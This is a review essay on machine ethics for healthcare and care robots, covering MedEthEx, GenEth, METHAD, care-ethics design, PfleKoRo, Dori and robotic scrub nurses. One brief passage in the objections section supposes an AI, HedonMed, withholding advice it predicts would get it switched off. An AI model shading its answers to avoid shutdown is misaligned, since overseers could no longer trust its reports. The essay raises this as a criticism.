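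2. The ethicist says which action is right.
3. The program subtracts the scores of the wrong action from those of the right one. It also does the subtraction the other way round, to get an example of a mistaken preference.
4. The program searches for a rule that fits all the correct preferences and none of the mistaken ones.

In the first training case, a man has an infection that is likely to kill him and that an antibiotic would almost certainly cure. He refuses the antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medicine. Trying again to change his mind scores +2 on nonmaleficence and +2 on beneficence, since it might save him, but −1 on autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2 on the same duties. The verdict is that the doctor should accept, because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the man's own body. Subtracting the scores for trying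 again from those for accepting gives −4 for nonmaleficence, −4 for beneficence and +3 for autonomy.

The table shows all four training cases, with the scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Verdict | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
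| A drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, apparently because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

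### The principle the program learned

The search in the last step uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces conditions a person can read and can work from very few examples. If N, B and A stand for the differences in nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, MedEthEx concluded that one action is better than the other when at least one of these conditions holds:

1. A is at least 3.
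2. N is at least −1, B is at least −3, and A is at least −1.
3. N is at least 1 and A is at least −2.
4. B is at least 3 and A is at least −2.

A health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any preventable harm to the patient or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise, the health worker should accept the refusal.

Four training cases were enough to cover all 18 possible ones, but with so few cases, an ethicist could have decided them all by hand. The treatment can prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm; it can bring no benefit, some benefit or a large benefit; and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases. The rule accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals. Of the other nine, it accepts only the two in which the treatment would prevent no harm and bring some benefit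 or none.

The learning showed that the verdicts do not fit a simple weighted sum, which is probably the first method a programmer would try. Anderson and colleagues say that giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the weighted scores cannot work, and two of their cases are enough to show it. Let the weights be n, b and a, all positive. The antibiotic verdict requires 3a to be greater than 4n + 4b. The chemotherapy verdict requires 2n + 2b to be greater than 2a, and therefore 4n + 4b to be greater than 4a. Together they require 3a to be greater than 4a, which is impossible. Anyone who accepts both verdicts must therefore treat a fully autonomous refusal as decisive, whatever the consequences for the patient, and weigh a less autonomous one against the other duties.

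### From adviser to robot

MedEthEx only gave advice. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, an article in which the Andersons describe their work for general readers, tells how they put a principle of this kind into Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could find a patient, walk over with the medicine, talk to the patient, and e-mail an overseer, typically a physician. The overseer first entered five things:

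- when the patient should take the medicine
- the most harm that could come of not taking it
- how long that harm would take to occur
- the most good the medicine could do
- how long it would take for that good to be lost

From these, Nao calculated how far each possible action satisfied or violated the three duties, and it updated the scores over time. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* (Lucas and Comstock, 2015) illustrates this with an imaginary patient, Edith, who is an hour late with her pill but can safely wait. A reminder then scores 0, 0, −1 and silence scores 0, 0, +2, so the robot stays silent. As the danger grows, the scores for a reminder rise to +1, +1, −1 and later to +2, +2, −1, and the robot speaks. Nao sent its e-mail only when the patient might be harmed or lose a considerable benefit.

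The robot's principle differed slightly from the one MedEthEx had learned. According to Scientific American, a health care robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. This version drops the condition that the refusal be less than fully autonomous, probably because Nao could not judge how autonomous a refusal was. A doctor who follows MedEthEx would not challenge the religious man with the infection, whereas Nao would keep reminding him and eventually report him. The stricter rule is defensible for a robot that can only remind and report, since a physician then takes over, but it means the robot gives a settled refusal less weight than a doctor should.

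### GenEth and the Ethical Turing Test

MedEthEx used duties fixed in advance. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a more general program that starts with no duties and builds them up in conversation with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, then a series of cases, naming the ethically relevant features and the right action in each.

The conversation is most useful when the ethicist's answers conflict. One dilemma is whether a car should take control from its driver. Suppose an ethicist says that it should take over from one speeding driver but not another, although both cases have the same scores. GenEth detects the contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the ethicist must either name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. For instance, if the second driver is rushing a passenger to hospital, preventing harm to a person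 becomes a new duty in the program. In an ordinary discussion, a philosopher might never have to say exactly which fact made the difference.

The Andersons later worked with Vincent Berenz, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, to apply principles derived from such cases to eldercare. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), Anderson, Anderson and Berenz report that they ran the system in simulation and on a real robot. Scientific American had earlier described a day in the life of an imaginary robot of this type, EthEl, which repeatedly compares its duties. It leaves its charger once its batteries are full, offers residents drinks, breaks off to fetch a nurse when one of them is in distress, and hands out medicine at ten. EthEl uses the same method as Nao, but it has more actions to choose from and needs a more complicated principle.

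To evaluate GenEth's principles, Anderson and Anderson devised an "Ethical Turing Test," named after Alan Turing's proposal for comparing a machine's answers with a person's. They wrote 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88%) matched the program's. All five agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11.

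These figures need some discounting. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. The team had trained the program on 60% of the questions, so agreement on those mainly showed that other ethicists shared the verdicts used in training, not that the principle works in new situations. Each dilemma had two possible actions, so guessing would have produced agreement about half the time.

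Anderson and Anderson thought they could improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features involved clearer. This would probably raise the score, but it would make the test easier to pass, because the program uses only those features. An ethicist who disagrees with the program may have noticed something in the story that the features don't cover.

At best, then, the test shows that the program reproduces the judgement of a few specialists on short written cases, not that the specialists are right. It also does not cover errors that a robot with a perfect principle could still make, such as mishearing a patient or working from a wrong estimate of the harm. The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about refusals of treatment, the dilemma for which the Andersons had built MedEthEx. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are less likely to leave such a sensitive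 decision to a machine.

### An algorithm trained on casebooks

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, knew of only one earlier attempt at an algorithm that advises on clinical ethics, MedEthEx. They wanted to cover more than one type of dilemma. Their program, METHAD, does not control a robot but advises on whether to go ahead with a medical intervention, in cases ranging from abortion and consent in minors to the withdrawal of treatment.

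METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network of nodes joined by weighted links. Each node stands for something a person can name, such as whether the patient has reached the age of majority, or the principle of beneficence. The user enters 20 facts about the case, including whether the patient prefers a longer life or a better one. Each node adds up the weighted values it receives, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and passes that number on. This repeats until the numbers stop changing. The last node gives the recommendation, from 0 for strongly against the intervention to 1 for strongly in favour.

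A genetic algorithm sets the map's weights. It starts from random guesses, keeps and combines those whose recommendations come closest to the ethicists' verdicts, makes an occasional random change, and repeats. Meier and colleagues preferred the map to the Andersons' logic because clinical cases are seldom clear-cut, and because so many interacting factors would have required a very long list of rules. They preferred it to a large neural network because it needs fewer cases and a person can read it. Its readability also helped the team work together, since the medical ethicists could say which concepts belonged in the map and which links between them made sense, and the programmers could then encode this.

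Meier and colleagues took their 69 cases from published collections, mostly textbooks and casebooks, as a guide to what clinical ethics committees recommend. Where a book had no answer, the ethicists at their institute supplied the one they thought a committee would most likely reach. The team had considered taking the verdicts from court judgments, but what is legal is not always ethical. They had also considered public surveys, but thought no survey could convey the detail of a clinical case.

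METHAD's outputs matched the verdicts in 92% of the cases used to train it and 75% of those held back for testing. In the test cases, the match rate was 92% for patients' refusals of treatment, 60% for requests for futile treatment and 27% for mental health, though there were only three mental health cases.

At first METHAD leaned much too far towards giving blood transfusions to competent Jehovah's Witnesses who had refused them, because in most of its training cases a large gain in life expectancy with few side effects had counted heavily in favour of treatment. The antibiotic case showed the same problem. METHAD improved only after Meier and colleagues added extra versions of cases in which autonomy was decisive. This is a good reason to have an ethicist check the output, since an engineer looking only at average scores could have missed an error that would be an assault on a real patient.

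The *American Journal of Bioethics* published several commentaries alongside the study. In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) welcomed METHAD's transparency. A committee that rejects the program's advice can see, for example, that it gave beneficence more weight than the program did, and can explain why. But they doubted that such a program could ever be more accurate than the committees it learns from. A program that looks for lung cancer can outperform radiologists because its training includes scans in which radiologists missed a cancer that later tests confirmed, but no later test can show whether an ethical decision was right. They added that the casebook decisions were rather obvious, and that a program trained on them may be of little help with hard cases.

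Other commentators focused on what Meier and colleagues had put into the program. *The AI Needed for Ethical Decision Making Does Not Exist* (2022) criticises the poorly defined problem and the mixture of sources, and questions whether anyone can program the ethical framework. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, compare METHAD with a rival, the ADC model, which considers the agent, the deed and the consequences. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, say the field has an ethical responsibility to automate justice. METHAD omits justice because its makers found no agreed theory of fair distribution, and MedEthEx had omitted it too. This is a serious gap for a robot that serves more than one person. Scientific American's opening example is a robot deciding which of two residents gets the television remote, and none of Nao's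 three duties would have helped it choose.

### Objections to the duties

Lucas and Comstock object to the moral theory behind the Andersons' work. The Andersons favour prima facie duties because these allow for needed exceptions, but Lucas and Comstock reply that this assumes people already know which exceptions are needed. They would have the robot aim only at enough welfare for everyone affected. Their imaginary machine, HedonMed, respects a patient's autonomy because people are happier when they control their own lives, and overrides it in the rare cases where welfare requires that. When it lacks time or information, it uses rules of thumb that look much like Ross's duties. Lucas and Comstock expect HedonMed to give the same answers as the Andersons' robot at first, but different ones as it learns more.

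Lucas and Comstock are right that the Andersons' method cannot correct a widely shared mistake, since it treats agreed verdicts as data. But they admit that they also begin from experts' verdicts, and they say that the technology HedonMed needs does not exist. They also wrongly describe the Andersons' robot as adding up the three scores for each action. In the antibiotic case, this would give 3 for trying again and −2 for accepting, the opposite of the verdict.

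HedonMed would also be hard to supervise. If it predicted that people would find an answer so inhumane that they would switch it off, it would have a decisive reason to withhold that answer. A nurse then couldn't tell whether its advice was its best estimate or only what it predicted she would tolerate. The Andersons' robot, by contrast, can cite the clause it applied and the cases the clause came from.

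Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, accept that a machine needs principles but reject ethicists' intuitions as their source. They argue that irrelevant details sway people's intuitions, and that professional ethicists do no better than anyone else. Their evidence for the second point is indirect, because the research they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not test their intuitions about cases. They also think that the Andersons' scores cannot protect one person when harming her would benefit many others. If falsely accusing a manager of fraud would benefit 10,000 shareholders by one point each, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh the benefit, but only −2 if there were one shareholder.

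This last objection is sound for a robot that serves many people, but matters less for one that reminds a single patient to take a pill. Hooker and Kim propose to derive rules from consistency instead. On their view, an action is wrong if the reasons for it would no longer hold once everyone with those reasons acted the same way. An ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to a meeting on time fails this test, because the city would crack down if all drivers did it. But the driver passes if the reason is narrow enough, such as being late for an appointment with the boss in heavy traffic, so Hooker and Kim require the most general honest description of the reasons. Somebody has to decide which description that is, so their method still requires the judgement they wanted to avoid, only at an earlier stage.

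The Andersons hold that a machine should not decide cases without consensus. Hooker and Kim object that doing nothing is also a choice. A medication robot could call a person instead, but that isn't neutral either, since the patient may not want the doctor to know.

### A carer's rule in a robot

The Andersons' scores show how a robot could learn a rule that is suitable only for people to follow, as Hutler and colleagues feared. In MedEthEx, "try again" means that a doctor talks to the patient once more, and it scores −1 on autonomy. The doctor can ask why the patient refuses, notice that he seems depressed, and drop the subject if he gets upset. Lucas and Comstock imagine a robot that reminds Edith every five minutes for two hours. A reminder from the robot also scores −1, although most patients would find it very different from talking to a doctor.

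The Andersons reply in part that people are more likely to agree on how machines ought to treat them than on how they ought to treat one another. Their practice also addresses the worry, since GenEth learns a separate principle for each domain, and medication reminders were one of its four domains. The worry therefore doesn't rule out the method, but it does mean that the ethicists must judge cases that involve a robot, and that someone who has watched patients with such a robot should help write them.

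Lucas and Comstock take the opposite view, that artificial agents have the same duties as human ones. The only extra duty they can think of is to always defer to human judgement, and they reject it because human judgement is prone to bias. A weaker duty, to call a person when the robot cannot judge a case, seems more plausible, and Nao already does something close to this when it sends e-mails.

People may also find out whether a principle suits a robot only once the robot is in use. The Andersons' robot learns its principle while engineers are designing the software, and the principle doesn't change afterward. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* discusses a different approach for robots built on language models, in which the robot rehearses situations in a simulated world and human partners constantly evaluate it. Such a robot would need ethicists, or other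 people, to evaluate it for as long as it was in use.

### The people the ethicists spoke for

The Andersons deliberately left nurses and patients out of the verdicts. Hooker and Kim quote them as writing that thinking long and deeply about ethics gives a person expertise, and that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of ethical dilemmas. Health workers do supply the details from which MedEthEx works out the scores. With Nao, a physician usually does this. Practitioners therefore provide the facts and leave the judgement to ethicists, much as in the invented case of water before surgery.

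Demaree-Cotton and colleagues propose going beyond experts by training software on very large numbers of ordinary people's judgements about simple cases. The Andersons have also moved in this direction, and their project's website, *Machine Ethics*, lists work since 2020 on bringing public opinion into policy decisions. Psychologists are best placed to measure how much experts and lay people differ. But even a perfect survey of the public would not reveal what a particular patient wants. METHAD has an advantage over Nao here because its questions include how much risk the patient is willing to take.

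The omission of nurses matters most before anyone gives a verdict, when the robot's possible actions are chosen. Nao could remind, wait or notify, and the ethicists could only rank those actions. Suppose an old woman refuses her tablet at noon because it makes her sick on an empty stomach and lunch is late. None of the three actions addresses the reason for her refusal, and an ethicist could rank them perfectly without learning what it was. A nurse would ask her why and bring the tablet back after lunch.

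## Nurses and care workers in the design of care robots

An engineer who knows only that a nurse's job includes "lifting patients out of bed" could miss much of what the task involves, as *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) shows. Defined by its goal, lifting means raising a patient at a safe angle, speed and force and putting him down in a wheelchair. A robot could do all of this without doing the other things a nurse does as she lifts a patient, such as checking his physical and neurological state, looking him in the eye and talking to him. The patient also learns whether to trust the nurse, which may affect whether he later tells her about a symptom or takes his tablets.

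Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe call an activity goal-directed when its point is a result outside the activity, such as getting somewhere by car, and practice-oriented when the point lies largely in doing it, as with having a drink with friends. Most work is both, because the same action can have several true descriptions. In an example they cite from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man moving a handle up and down is also contracting his muscles, pumping water and doing his job. In their view, a robot may take over the goal-directed part of a care activity as long as people keep the practice-oriented part.

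Some patients regard being lifted only as transport. A woman who would get up by herself if she could may prefer a machine that obeys her to a kind person she has to call. So a nurse can explain everything that lifting involves and still be unable to say how a particular patient ought to be lifted. The two writers would mostly leave this choice to the patient, with tighter limits in nursing homes, where many people depend on shared procedures. They also worry that institutions that have paid for robots will use them regardless of what patients prefer.

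### Tronto's phases of care

The fuller description of lifting comes from care ethics, an approach to moral philosophy that starts from relationships between people who depend on one another rather than from universal rules. Carol Gilligan first formulated it, and Joan Tronto later divided care into four phases, each with its own moral quality. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues, 2021) summarises these phases, and the last column of the table applies them to a patient who has slid down his bed.

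| Phase | Moral quality | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about: noticing a need | Attentiveness | The nurse sees that he is uncomfortable |
| Taking care of: accepting responsibility for it | Responsibility | She deals with it now instead of leaving it for the next shift |
| Caregiving: doing the work | Competence | She moves him without hurting him |
| Care-receiving: the person responds | Responsiveness | He winces, and she changes her grip |

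Tronto treats competence as a moral matter, so good intentions do not excuse a nurse who drops a patient. In the fourth phase, good care depends partly on how the patient reacts, so a lift can follow the procedure exactly and still go badly. Tronto later added a fifth phase, "caring with", in which the citizens of a democracy share the work of care and trust one another to do it.

### From a practice to a design

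Value sensitive design is a method from computer ethics in which designers identify the values of the people a system will affect and treat those values as requirements. One criticism is that it does not tell designers which values to promote. In *Designing Robots for Care*, van Wynsberghe (2012) took the values from Tronto's four phases of care and called the result care-centred value sensitive design.

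Van Wynsberghe then applied her framework to a robot she invented, the "wee-bot", which collects urine from children having chemotherapy. *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots* (van Wynsberghe, 2013) presents this as demonstrating that ethical values can become technical requirements. The University of Twente's *Designing robots with care* lists five components of her framework, which apply to the wee-bot roughly as follows.

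1. **Context.** The robot works on a children's cancer ward. The same task in a private home would involve other people and other routines.
2. **Practice.** Nurses collect the urine so that a laboratory can test it for toxins from the chemotherapy. These toxins can pass through the skin, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing.
3. **Actors.** The child, the nurse and the oncologist all have a part in the task, and the robot would join them.
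4. **Type of robot.** The designer decides what the robot can do and how much it does without instruction.
5. **Values.** The designer asks how attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness appear in the practice now, and how they would appear with the robot.

The wee-bot travels to the child's room by itself but waits there until a nurse confirms that she is present. It takes the urine sample from the toilet or a waste container, so it never has to attach anything to the child's body. It then returns to the nurse and notifies her that it has the sample, whereas an engineer who knew only the goal would probably send it straight to the laboratory. The nurse chooses whether to send the sample to the laboratory or let the robot analyze it and report to the oncologist. She never touches the urine, but she still sees the child and is still responsible for getting the result to the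 doctor.

This works because collecting urine is physically separate from paying attention to the child. In lifting, the same movements both move the person and show them attention, so the analysis gives a much less definite answer.

The design protects nurses from toxins but saves them little time, since one of them has to be at the door twice. People who work on such wards should judge whether the extra contact with the child is worth that time. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, who both worked in philosophy when they wrote about the wee-bot, describe it as hypothetical. They ask for research that combines philosophical analysis with close knowledge of hospitals and of patients' views.

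Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues (2024) applied the method among care workers in Austria in *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, and knew of no earlier study that had followed it with real participants. They accompanied seven care workers for four to eight hours each, interviewed six, and held three workshops, each with one care worker and one care-home resident. They included residents because the care workers tended to say that good care depends on who is receiving it.

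Vetter and colleagues did not start from Tronto's four values because the participants' experience might not fit them. One theme they found, how care workers look after themselves, is not among those values. They ended with six fictional scenes about robots in care, meant to make designers think about conflicts before building anything. Two years later, in the Delft mechanical engineering thesis *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) still called care-centred value sensitive design a theoretical model.

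### Can a robot follow an ethics without rules?

Tronto argues that general principles are too broad to justify what a carer does in a particular case. On this view, good carers pay attention, listen, and adapt to each person. A robot runs on instructions, so a designer who writes "be attentive" into its specification may have misunderstood care ethics.

Pirni and colleagues accept that robots cannot sympathise with anyone, and conclude that robots need principles more than people do, because a robot has no character to guide it. They propose two principles, autonomy and vulnerability, which they call "orientative". The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought that some ideas of reason guide our thinking without being strict rules. The robot would also learn from people's approval and disapproval, and so develop what Pirni and colleagues call a "synthetic sensitivity".

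This reply is faithful to care ethics, but it does not help a programmer much. Pirni and colleagues give neither of their two principles, autonomy and vulnerability, priority over the other, even in extreme conflicts. Suppose an old man who often falls does not want a robot to watch him in the bathroom. Respecting his autonomy would mean switching the camera off, but his vulnerability is a reason to leave it on. A patient's disapproval is also not always a reason to stop. A patient with dementia may hate having a wound cleaned, but a robot that learned to leave him alone would be neglecting him.

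A simpler reply, based on the wee-bot, is that the robot need not follow care ethics. It follows a rule that any programmer can write, such as waiting until the nurse confirms she is there, and the nurse provides the attentiveness. The designer uses care ethics to decide which work to leave to the nurse. This fits van Wynsberghe's later argument, with Robbins, for safe machines instead of moral ones. This approach does not work for a robot alone with a patient at home.

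### PfleKoRo: a robot arm for turning patients

PfleKoRo was a German project in which nurses, physicians, healthcare researchers and engineers developed a robot arm for bedside nursing. The arm was meant to help turn bedridden patients onto their side, or to hold up a leg while the nurse changed a dressing. The team chose these tasks after asking users what they needed. In 2021, before the engineers had a prototype to show, Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues held three online focus groups with 16 nurses (*Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, 2022). They also interviewed four intensive-care patients and four relatives.

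They followed BS 8611, a British standard for the ethical design of robots. First they listed the ethical risks, then wrote requirements to reduce them and decided how to check each requirement. A legal expert reviewed the list, and a nurse on the research team reviewed what the participants had added.

The nurses contributed details that would be hard to get from a specification. When two nurses turn a patient, the one on the far side may see a wound and tell her colleague, but a robot in her place would not. Another nurse feared that the robot's arm might break a bone if the patient's muscles resisted. Some expected patients to lose abilities they still had if the robot always did the work. A catalogue of harms built from verbs like "puncture" and "poison" is likely to miss this kind of slow harm.

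Nurses had different worries from patients and relatives. The researchers asked each nurse to name up to three of the most important issues. Safety got 10 mentions, the effort of using the robot 8, its off-putting appearance 5, and patients' loss of abilities 4. Only one nurse named the effect on staffing levels, but six of the eight patients and relatives raised it, mostly because they feared the robot would replace nurses. The comparison is rough, because the patients and relatives had short interviews with only one question about negative consequences. Still, a team that consulted only nurses might have ranked staffing near the bottom.

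Published research identified some risks that neither group had raised. It warned that software trained on too narrow a population makes more mistakes with everyone else, so the camera might misjudge the position of a black patient's leg. Nielsen and colleagues therefore required the robot to work equally well with different skin colours and accents, and with male and female voices. The literature also conflicted with the nurses' wishes. The nurses suggested giving the robot a name and making it look less industrial, but the project required limits on humanlike design so that patients would not be deceived about what the robot was.

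Two healthcare researchers and an engineer then copied the ethical requirements into the project's central list, alongside the technical ones. This gave the nurses' concerns a better chance of influencing the robot's design than a separate ethics report would have. But the published articles do not link individual requirements to changes in the robot. The prototype's camera and microphone stored no information about patients and had no internet connection. This matches the requirement to collect as little data as possible, but data-protection law requires much the same. The prototype still looked rather technical.

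*Acceptance of a robotic system for nursing care* (Madi, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 27 nurses, 20 care recipients and 20 relatives. The nurses watched a live demonstration and the others watched a video. Across all questions about ethical concerns, participants rejected the concern in 77% of answers and agreed with it in 7%.

| Statement | Who answered | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| I would use the robot, or agree to its use | Everyone | 82% |
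| I could manage alone where a second nurse is usually needed | Nurses | 89% |
| The workload would be the same or higher | Nurses | 23% |
| The robot could improve the care situation for the patient | Care recipients and relatives | 58% |
| The robot could have a bad effect on staffing levels | Everyone | 25% |

These figures are favourable, but none of the participants had used the robot. The team had planned to let nurses test it on hospital wards, but the pandemic delayed its development. The participants were volunteers from one university hospital and one nursing home, and both institutions were more used to research projects than most. None of the care recipients found the robot frightening. However, the nurses who expected it to frighten patients were thinking mainly of older people and people with dementia, and the survey did not include anyone with dementia.

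The feature nurses liked most, being able to turn a patient alone with the arm's help, may also be the reason for their most common fear, that managers will put one nurse on a shift that used to have two. One nurse told Madi and colleagues, roughly, that because time and efficiency matter so much, nurses would be told to get by without a colleague. A nurse working alone would also lose the help of a colleague who might have noticed a wound. No change to the arm would remove this problem, since the hospital decides how many nurses to employ.

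### Dori: 47 professionals and no older people

In *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home* (2022), Kim, Choi and colleagues connect practitioners' answers much more directly to particular features of a robot. Their robot, Dori, looks like a teddy bear and is meant for frail people who live at home in South Korea. They consulted 25 nurses and other medical workers, who averaged almost 14 years of experience, and 22 care workers, who averaged about seven. Both groups helped choose Dori's services, such as memory games and medicine reminders, and then answered questions about two dilemmas.

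In the first dilemma, Mr A has nearly fallen twice. He leaves the bathroom door open so the robot can watch over him, but he does not want it to watch him undress. In the second, Mr K refuses his lunchtime medicine because it makes him very sleepy, and the robot keeps telling him to take it. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the strongest agreement.

| Statement | Care workers | Medical staff |
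|---|---|---|
| The robot's watching is treatment and does not harm dignity | 6.05 | 4.88 |
| Detecting falls matters more than dignity or privacy | 6.41 | 5.48 |
| The robot should stop filming at once when asked | 3.82 | 5.28 |
| The robot should stop prompting at once when the person refuses medicine | 3.09 | 3.20 |

The two groups agreed about medicine but not about filming. Kim and colleagues think they differed on filming because care workers see observing people and keeping records as part of their job. The care workers also disagreed among themselves. The published table lists a standard deviation of 5.33 for their answers about stopping the camera, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. The reported test result fits if 5.33 is the variance, in which case the standard deviation would be about 2.3 points, a very wide spread.

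Kim and colleagues based Dori's ethical settings on the care workers' answers, because the robot would take over part of their work. This led to three features:

- **Tracking without pictures.** Dori's software finds points on the body in each camera image and follows how the joints move. If the hip angle goes from 0 to about −70 degrees, the person has probably fallen. Dori can do this without storing any images.
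- **A delayed stop.** When someone tells Dori to turn off the camera, it explains why it is watching and asks again. It stops at the second refusal, or asks up to three times if it is carrying out a task for a caregiver.
- **A limit on reminders.** Dori suggests the medicine three times, then gives up and sends a record to the family and medical staff.

The limit on reminders is a useful rule of a kind that the Andersons' ethicists never had to supply, and it would have spared the imaginary Edith two hours of repeated reminders. Support for it was weak, though, because the care workers rated a policy that is hard to combine with it almost as highly. They gave an average of 4.82 to stopping after about three refusals and 4.77 to insisting until the person had taken the full dose.

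Tracking joints solves only part of Mr A's problem. Nobody can later see a picture of him naked, but the robot still watches him undress, which he had asked it not to do.

None of the 47 participants took part as an older person who might live with Dori. Kim and colleagues assumed that older people want what their families want, and left disagreements between them out of the study. When the professionals disagreed about how quickly to obey Mr A, the team followed the group that was less willing to obey him. The care workers may be right, since a fall in a bathroom can kill. But working in care does not give people the authority to decide how much privacy someone else should give up for safety.

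The questions about Mr K had the same fault as Nao's three possible actions. They were about how long the robot should persist, although Mr K had given a good reason for refusing. A nurse could ask his doctor about reducing the dose or moving it to bedtime. Experienced practitioners could have suggested this, but the survey asked them only to rate what the robot was already going to do.

### Patients as designers in Barcelona

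*Robots in healthcare* (Torras, 2024) describes a small robot arm that feeds people in large healthcare centres, using a camera, a force sensor and a tablet. Several engineers and a social scientist developed it with managers, physicians, nurses, technicians and sixty volunteer patients at the Pere Virgili health park in Barcelona.

Feeding is a good task to involve patients in, because an observer can easily miss what matters to the person eating. A nurse can see whether a patient swallows safely, but only the patient knows whether the spoon arrives too soon or whether he would rather have the potatoes before the fish. The patient's response to care is Tronto's fourth phase, and it helps to explain why Torras lists personalisation among the lessons of the work.

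Her account is a lecture abstract. It includes no trial results and attributes no feature to the nurses or the patients, so it is evidence that such a varied group can produce a prototype, but not that the group's variety made the prototype better. The same is true to some extent of PfleKoRo and Dori. None of these projects compared a version built with practitioners to one built without them.

### Late advice and bad working conditions

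Practitioners sometimes see a robot only when it is finished. *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) quotes a caregiver at a nursing home in Suzhou, China, where a company had brought in a robot to handle residents' urine and faeces. The caregiver said that residents had to lie still in one position and that the machine rubbed their skin, so the staff went back to doing the work themselves. Anyone who had worked there could probably have warned the company that frail people cannot lie still for long and that their skin is easily damaged, but by the time the company asked, the staff could only reject the robot. This is one person's account of one machine, but it shows why it was sensible for PfleKoRo to involve nurses early, even though they had to imagine a robot they had never seen.

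The nursing scholars Schoenhofer and Boykin, writing with van Wynsberghe in *Engaging Robots as Nursing Partners in Caring* (2019), argue that nurses need guidance on sharing their practice with robots if they are to have real influence on how people design, introduce and evaluate them. That influence would be welcome, but not everything nurses now do is worth copying. On the cancer ward, for example, nurses who are short of time handle toxic urine without protective clothing. Tired and overworked carers can also be rude to old people in ways that a robot would not be, a point Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe take from Amanda Sharkey, who has written about robots and the dignity of older people. A patient in the PfleKoRo interviews similarly said that "the robot is never in a bad mood".

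Bad conditions can also distort nurses' advice. Some of the nurses who watched PfleKoRo's arm thought they would be faster without it, and they may well have been right. But without it they would have to lift the patient's leg themselves, and their colleagues thought the arm's greatest benefit was that it would spare their backs.

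## Surgical assistants and robots in the operating theatre

The 2023 call for practitioners' help used surgical robots as its example, so the operating theatre is an obvious place to look for that help. Unlike patients in ward or home care, surgical patients are usually unconscious, so they depend on the people around the table to notice mistakes and refuse things on their behalf.

### What the people beside the surgeon do

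A scrub nurse stands in the sterile field, the area around the wound that staff keep free of germs, and hands instruments to the surgeon. A circulating nurse works outside the field and fetches supplies. A surgical assistant helps the surgeon operate, for example by holding tissue out of the way or guiding the camera. Scrub nurses sometimes do this work too.

*Humanoid robots in the operating room* lists the scrub nurse's tasks as maintaining sterility, laying out instruments, anticipating the next step, and handing over each instrument at the right moment and the right way round. Surgeons often ask for an instrument without speaking. *Early Prediction for Physical Human Robot Collaboration in the Operating Room* (2017) describes how they may lean forward, gesture or glance at it instead. A nurse who has followed the operation will often have the instrument ready.

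Scrub nurses also count sponges, needles and instruments with a colleague, so that nothing stays in the patient when the surgeon closes the wound. They speak up when they notice a problem, such as a torn glove or an item missing from the count.

Some of these duties matter more ethically than others. Handing over scissors two seconds late is usually just a nuisance, though it can be dangerous when an artery is bleeding. A nurse who ignores a torn glove to avoid annoying the surgeon wrongs the patient, who bears the risk without knowing it. Guarding sterility, counting and speaking up can all require a nurse to interrupt the surgeon she is there to help.

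Engineers have mostly built robots to pass instruments. *Versatile end effector for laparoscopic robotic scrub nurse* compares eight robotic scrub nurses from 2005 to 2023, and credits two with a way to maintain sterility and a third with a partial one. Maintaining sterility here probably means that the robot keeps its own gripper clean, not that it notices a surgeon's torn glove.

### Robots that pass instruments

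Early robots of this kind waited for a request. Gestonurse, which engineers at Purdue University presented in 2012, recognised a surgeon's hand signals through a camera and picked up the matching instrument with a magnetic gripper. Penelope, a commercial robot, responded to speech.

*An eye-tracking based robotic scrub nurse* tested a later robot that let surgeons wearing eye-tracking glasses choose an instrument by looking at its place on a screen. Each surgeon operated twice on a pig's colon outside the animal's body, removing a section and sewing the ends together. They worked once with only a human nurse and once with a nurse and the robot, which handled six instruments. This design can show whether the robot helps a team that includes a nurse, but not whether it could replace the nurse.

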